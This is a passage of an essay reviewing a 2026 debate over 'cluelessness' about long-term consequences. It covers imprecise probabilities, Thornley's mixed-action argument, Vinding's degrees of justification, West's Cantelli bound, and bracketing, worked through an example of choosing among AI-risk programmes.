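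Such a project is reliably good only if the outcome it aims at is better than the alternative and the project makes that outcome more likely without doing greater harm elsewhere. Even a project that mostly works as intended can do more harm than good. Suppose it moves 10 percentage points of probability from AI takeover to rule by benevolent people, and 1 point from AI takeover to rule by malevolent people. If benevolent rule is 1 unit better than AI takeover and malevolent rule is 5 units worse, the project gains 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 units. If malevolent rule is 20 units worse, the project loses 0.10 units. Judging whether the project does good therefore requires knowing whether 5 or 20 is nearer the truth.

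Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill take the opposite view in a 2021 paper that DiGiovanni quotes. They don't think any plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for giving priority to the far future. They think work on AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 under every probability function in any reasonable set. That threshold is well below the roughly 0.022 lives per $100 that bed nets save directly, at $4,500 a life. But if they are right, work on AI risk does at least some good under every function. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how often such work could backfire.

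Neither side offers much evidence. Anyone can make a project's value uncertain by writing down a range that includes zero, and Greaves and MacAskill's confidence, as DiGiovanni quotes it, is a judgement about what is reasonable. Jim Buhler's essay *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) suggests a better way to test the third premise. He starts with a simple case, involving a button and a certain catastrophe, in which a preference looks clearly justified. He then adds realistic doubts and ways the choice could backfire, one at a time, to see where the justification disappears. If the justification survived in even one real choice, the premise would be false as stated. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question's difficulty doesn't prove that nobody could ever reach a reasonable view of it through careful investigation.

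### Replies to the usual ways out

Many people accept that they are missing important considerations but think they can act sensibly anyway. DiGiovanni answers six versions of this idea:

- *Symmetry.* Perhaps the unknown considerations are as likely to favour one option as the other, so they cancel. He replies that discovering a new argument against a project should change what one expects the remaining unknown arguments to be like. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the reasons for more optimism and more pessimism balanced exactly.
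- *Extrapolation.* Perhaps the unknown considerations resemble the known ones. But people notice the arguments that interest them, that their friends discuss or that make action look worthwhile. The known arguments are therefore a biased sample, and nobody knows the direction of the bias.
- *Past success.* An altruist in 1800 who promoted peace and careful reflection would have done well by present standards, so the same aims may be good now. DiGiovanni replies that the following two centuries depended mostly on familiar social and economic forces, while the far future may depend on things like the colonisation of space by superintelligent AI.
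- *Simple rules.* Long arguments have more steps that can fail, so it may be safer to rely on direct effects. He accepts that each complicated effect is less likely, but thinks there may be so many of them that together they matter more.
- *Preventing lock-in.* Some events, such as an AI takeover, might happen soon and have permanent results, so people may be able to foresee and influence them. This meets the same two difficulties as AI control: nobody knows precisely how good the alternatives are, or what else the work would change.
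- *Building capacity.* People could save money, do research and leave the decisions to better-informed successors. DiGiovanni replies that saving may leave an urgent opportunity without funds, and that research may draw attention to a plan that turns out worse than the default.

DiGiovanni rejects the argument that even weak evidence should break a tie between options, on the grounds that the options are incomparable, not equal. If two options are incomparable, a little evidence for one doesn't settle which is better, just as the half-point bonus for Programme A didn't.

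His replies to symmetry and extrapolation work well against anyone who claims that the unknowns balance exactly. His reply about capacity is less convincing, because learning more is a response to the problem he describes, and the harms he mentions look no larger than the likely benefits. He would answer that this comparison of harms and benefits is another intuition about total consequences, and that people have no good reason to trust such intuitions.

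The argument may also apply too widely. Even when people choose a job, their models are incomplete and they miss some considerations, yet nobody concludes that they can't choose sensibly. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how ordinary choices work and have a record of getting them right. That seems correct, and it means his conclusion should be weaker wherever a team has such understanding or such a record.

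### The 2026 competition

In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument in June 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. They offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that 76 essays came in by August and none won this prize, which remains open. The judges gave three smaller awards and said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

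The judges were Mogensen, the researcher Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. They know the argument as well as anyone, but all three had helped develop it or related ideas, so the fact that they did not change their minds is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### Mixed actions

Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that accepts imprecise probabilities but still excludes some options. Suppose the team that gives scenario 3 a probability of 20% tosses a coin and runs A on heads and B on tails. The expected value is then the average of the two. If scenario 1 has a probability of 20%, this is (3.4 + 6.0)/2 = 4.7, and if it has a probability of 60%, it is (7.0 + 2.4)/2 = 4.7. The average is also 4.7 at every probability in between, because A gains as much as B loses when the probability of scenario 1 rises. The coin toss therefore beats C, at 4.4, under every probability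 function in the set, which neither A nor B does alone. Once the coin toss is an option, the maximality rule excludes C.

This is an instance of a general result. Under standard assumptions, if an option isn't the best under any probability function in the set, some random mixture of other options is better under all of them. If an option is uniquely best under at least one function, nothing else is better under all of them. Thornley recommends avoiding options that are never best and choosing one that is uniquely best under some function, which for the team means A or B. He doesn't recommend tossing the coin, since a mixture is never uniquely best.

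Thornley looks for options that are never best by comparing each with its close neighbours. It's hard to imagine any amount of reflection showing that donating exactly $5.00 does more good than donating either $4.99 or $5.01, so $5.00 probably isn't the best amount under any function. One commenter worried that this test would exclude every amount. Thornley replied that an extreme option, such as giving away all one's money, can pass because there is no larger donation to compare it with.

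Clifton thought the argument was neat but had three doubts about it. First, being best under one function is weak support for an option that may be terrible under another. Second, it may be impossible in practice to tell which options are never best. Third, people who don't prefer either result of a coin toss to some other option may not have to prefer the toss to that option. If the team tosses the coin and gets heads, for example, it has to choose between A, worth 3.4 to 7.0, and C, worth 4.4, and the rule no longer gives it a reason to carry on with A.

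The team could avoid this last problem by splitting its grant equally between A and B, which is also worth 4.7 under every function if returns are constant. However, it would then have to start two programmes, and if starting each one uses more than about 6% of the grant, or two months, the split no longer beats C.

C also fares better if the team is less sure about the slowdown. The even mixture of A and B beats C only when scenario 3 has a probability below about 29%. If the team agrees only that each scenario has a probability of at least 20%, scenario 3's probability can be as high as 60%. C is then best under some probability functions, and Thornley's argument doesn't exclude it.

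### Degrees of justification

Another response is that the maximality rule is too sensitive to a single dissenting probability function. If a million functions favour A over B and one favours B, the rule gives no verdict at all. Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which shared second place, proposes that one option can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree. In one of his suggested formulas, m is the midpoint of an option's range of expected values and h is half the width of that range. The degree to which X is better than Y is

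(m_X − m_Y) / (h_X + h_Y).

A result of 1 or more means that the ranges don't overlap. With scenario 3 at 20%, A's range runs from 3.4 to 7.0, so its midpoint is 5.2 and its half-width is 1.8. B's midpoint is 4.2, with the same half-width, and C is always 4.4. A is better than C to degree 0.44 and better than B to degree 0.28, and C is better than B to degree 0.11. The team would choose A, with moderate justification.

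In this example, the formula ranks the programmes as if scenario 1 had a probability of 40%, the middle of its range, but the team has no reason to trust that value more than the values at either end.

Clifton raised a more technical problem, that consequences which are the same whichever option someone chooses can reverse the ranking. Vinding gave an example with four probability functions in reply:

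| | Expected values under the four functions | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Y | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| Shared background | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| X with the background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Y with the background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

X ranks higher alone, but Y ranks higher once the background is added to both. Vinding replies that this reversal can happen only where the maximality rule gives no ranking, and that other graded formulas may avoid it. He is right that a rule with an odd feature may still be better than one that gives no guidance. But a team would be uneasy if its choice between two programmes could depend on events that neither would affect.

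DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can say where the ranges begin and end. If no one can, the degrees are as vague as the original comparison. Vinding answers that a graded rule still leaves far fewer cases undecided. Vinding also thinks the arguments for cautious capacity-building outweigh those against it, partly because greater capacity lets people act on considerations they discover later.

### Unawareness as unfinished calculation

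West argues in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) that people often already have the relevant facts but haven't combined them. For example, someone may know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms for each calorie they provide. If she then realises that a campaign against beef could increase the total number of days animals spend in factory farms, she has worked this out from facts she already knew.

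West asks how likely further thought is to reverse a verdict. Let v be the current estimate of how much better A is than C, and let R be the expected squared amount by which unlimited further thought would change it. He assumes that a reasonable person can't predict the direction of her own future changes of mind, since she would otherwise make them now. A standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then gives

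probability of reversal ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

When the three scenarios are equally likely, A's lead over C is 0.33 points. If the team expects further thought to move that lead by about 1 point (R = 1), the upper limit on the chance of a reversal is 90%, which gives little assurance. The limit would fall to 10% if the expected movement were about 0.11 points, or if the lead were 3 points and the expected movement were still 1 point. The formula therefore supports acting on large differences sooner than on small ones.

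West estimates R from how much recent considerations have changed the verdict. He thinks people usually start with the considerations they expect to matter most, so the changes should shrink as they go on. The chess program Stockfish uses a similar rule, searching for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. In one of West's examples, its choice changed on the 16th and 18th rounds of calculation, and it stopped on the 20th because the same move had ranked first for three rounds.

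A commenter objected that chess programs can rely on such rules because their makers have tuned them on huge numbers of games, while nobody has tuned a rule on the long-term future. West replied that the inequality holds in any domain, but agreed that some scepticism about estimates of R is justified. The concession matters because R is itself an expectation about considerations nobody has found, so anyone who accepts DiGiovanni's second premise will say that R has no single value either.

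West also expects that people who think hard about a question will rarely miss a decisive argument that needed no new facts. Wei Dai's argument about visible safety problems looks like one of these rare misses, since strategists apparently overlooked it for decades. West also doesn't claim that the person's information is good. The person's conclusion could be wrong because of facts she doesn't have, even if further thought would never change her mind.

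### Bracketing

A person who knows that bed nets save children but has no idea how they affect the distant future might reasonably base the decision on the children. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into two decision rules. Both divide the consequences of a choice among beneficiaries, which may be individual people or regions of space and time.

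*Bottom-up bracketing* means comparing the options for each beneficiary separately, dropping every beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adding up the effects on the rest. *Top-down bracketing* means finding the largest groups of beneficiaries for which it is clear which option is better overall, and preferring the option that is better for those groups.

In a version of Mogensen's example, a donation to buy nets is worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, and a donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to a sick child. The outcome for future people is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% after a donation to Make-A-Wish, and anywhere from 20% to 80% after a donation for nets. (Kollin and colleagues put the lower limit at 30%, but then the nets could never be better for future people, and the donor would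 not be clueless about which donation is better for them.) Counting everyone, Make-A-Wish is worth 6 and the nets are worth anything from −60 to 30, so the maximality rule permits both. Under either form of bracketing, the donor sets future people aside and chooses the nets, because they are worth 10 to the child they save and Make-A-Wish is worth only 1 to the sick child.

Bottom-up and top-down bracketing disagree when effects are unclear for each person but clear for the group. Suppose an unknown event decides which of two people receives 10 units under option X, while the other gets nothing. Under option Y, both receive 4 for certain and a third person receives 1. If the event could have any probability from 10% to 90%, it is unclear which option is better for either of the first two people. Bottom-up bracketing therefore counts only the third person and selects Y, even though X always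 provides 10 units in total and Y only 9. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down form because it avoids this kind of mistake.

*Bottom-up bracketing*, an essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially that shared second place in the competition, defends the other form. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so a total across people shouldn't override one person's clear complaint. DiGiovanni found this somewhat persuasive. Mogensen was less sure, because the result may depend on how one identifies people who don't exist yet.

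Both forms can also rank options in a circle. In this example, "unknown" means that the expected value could be anything from −10 to 10:

| Beneficiary | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | unknown |
| Second | unknown | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | unknown | 1 |

Between X and Y, only the first person's verdict is clear, and it favours X. In the same way, Y beats Z because of the second person, and Z beats X because of the third. Someone who paid a small fee for each swap could go from Y to X, from X to Z and from Z back to Y. She would then have the option she started with and less money. Kollin and colleagues show that a version of bracketing that considers the whole sequence of choices avoids such losses, though the ranking is still circular.

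They think bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits over work for the far future. But the result depends on how someone divides the consequences. Instead of separating the children from everyone else, a donor could separate out one possible world with an enormous number of happy people, which the donation might make less likely. DiGiovanni, who helped write the paper, doubts that anyone has shown one division to be the right one. He also points out that the bracketed effects still matter, even if nobody can tell which option they favour.

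### Two different choices

Cluelessness affects a donor choosing between AI risk and malaria differently from a team choosing between Programmes A, B and C. Let V be the value of avoiding an existential catastrophe, r the amount by which a programme reduces the risk, and s the value of its other effects. The programme's total value is Vr + s. To compare it with bed nets, the donor needs a view about all the side effects in s and about V, including whether a future run by people would be better than one run by AI.

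The donor's priorities should depend on which of DiGiovanni's premises she rejects. If she rejects the first because she thinks bracketing is a legitimate impartial reason, she should probably favour near-term causes. These may include work on AI risk if catastrophe could come within a few years, since a catastrophe that soon would kill people alive today. If she accepts the first premise but trusts best guesses, she should take into account as many strange and remote considerations as she can, and work on AI risk may or may not still come first.

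The team's funders have already decided that existential catastrophe is worth preventing, so the team can compare programmes by r alone and set aside the questions about space colonisation and the value of the far future. However, r may still be negative. If Dai's argument means that A's payoff in scenario 1 could be anything from −5 to 10, and the scenarios are equally likely, then A's expected value could be anything from 0 to 5. C's expected value of 4.67 is higher than A's over most of that range but not all of it, so the maximality rule permits both.

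Some comparisons still hold. Suppose A's original payoffs are right, except that the more general tests suggested earlier raise its payoff in scenario 2 to 4. The improved programme is then better than the original under every probability function that gives scenario 2 any chance. With scenario 3 at 20%, it is worth between 5.2 and 7.6, so it also beats C under every function, and the team can drop C without knowing how likely scenario 1 is. B remains permissible because it is worth 6.0 when scenario 1 has a probability of only 20%.
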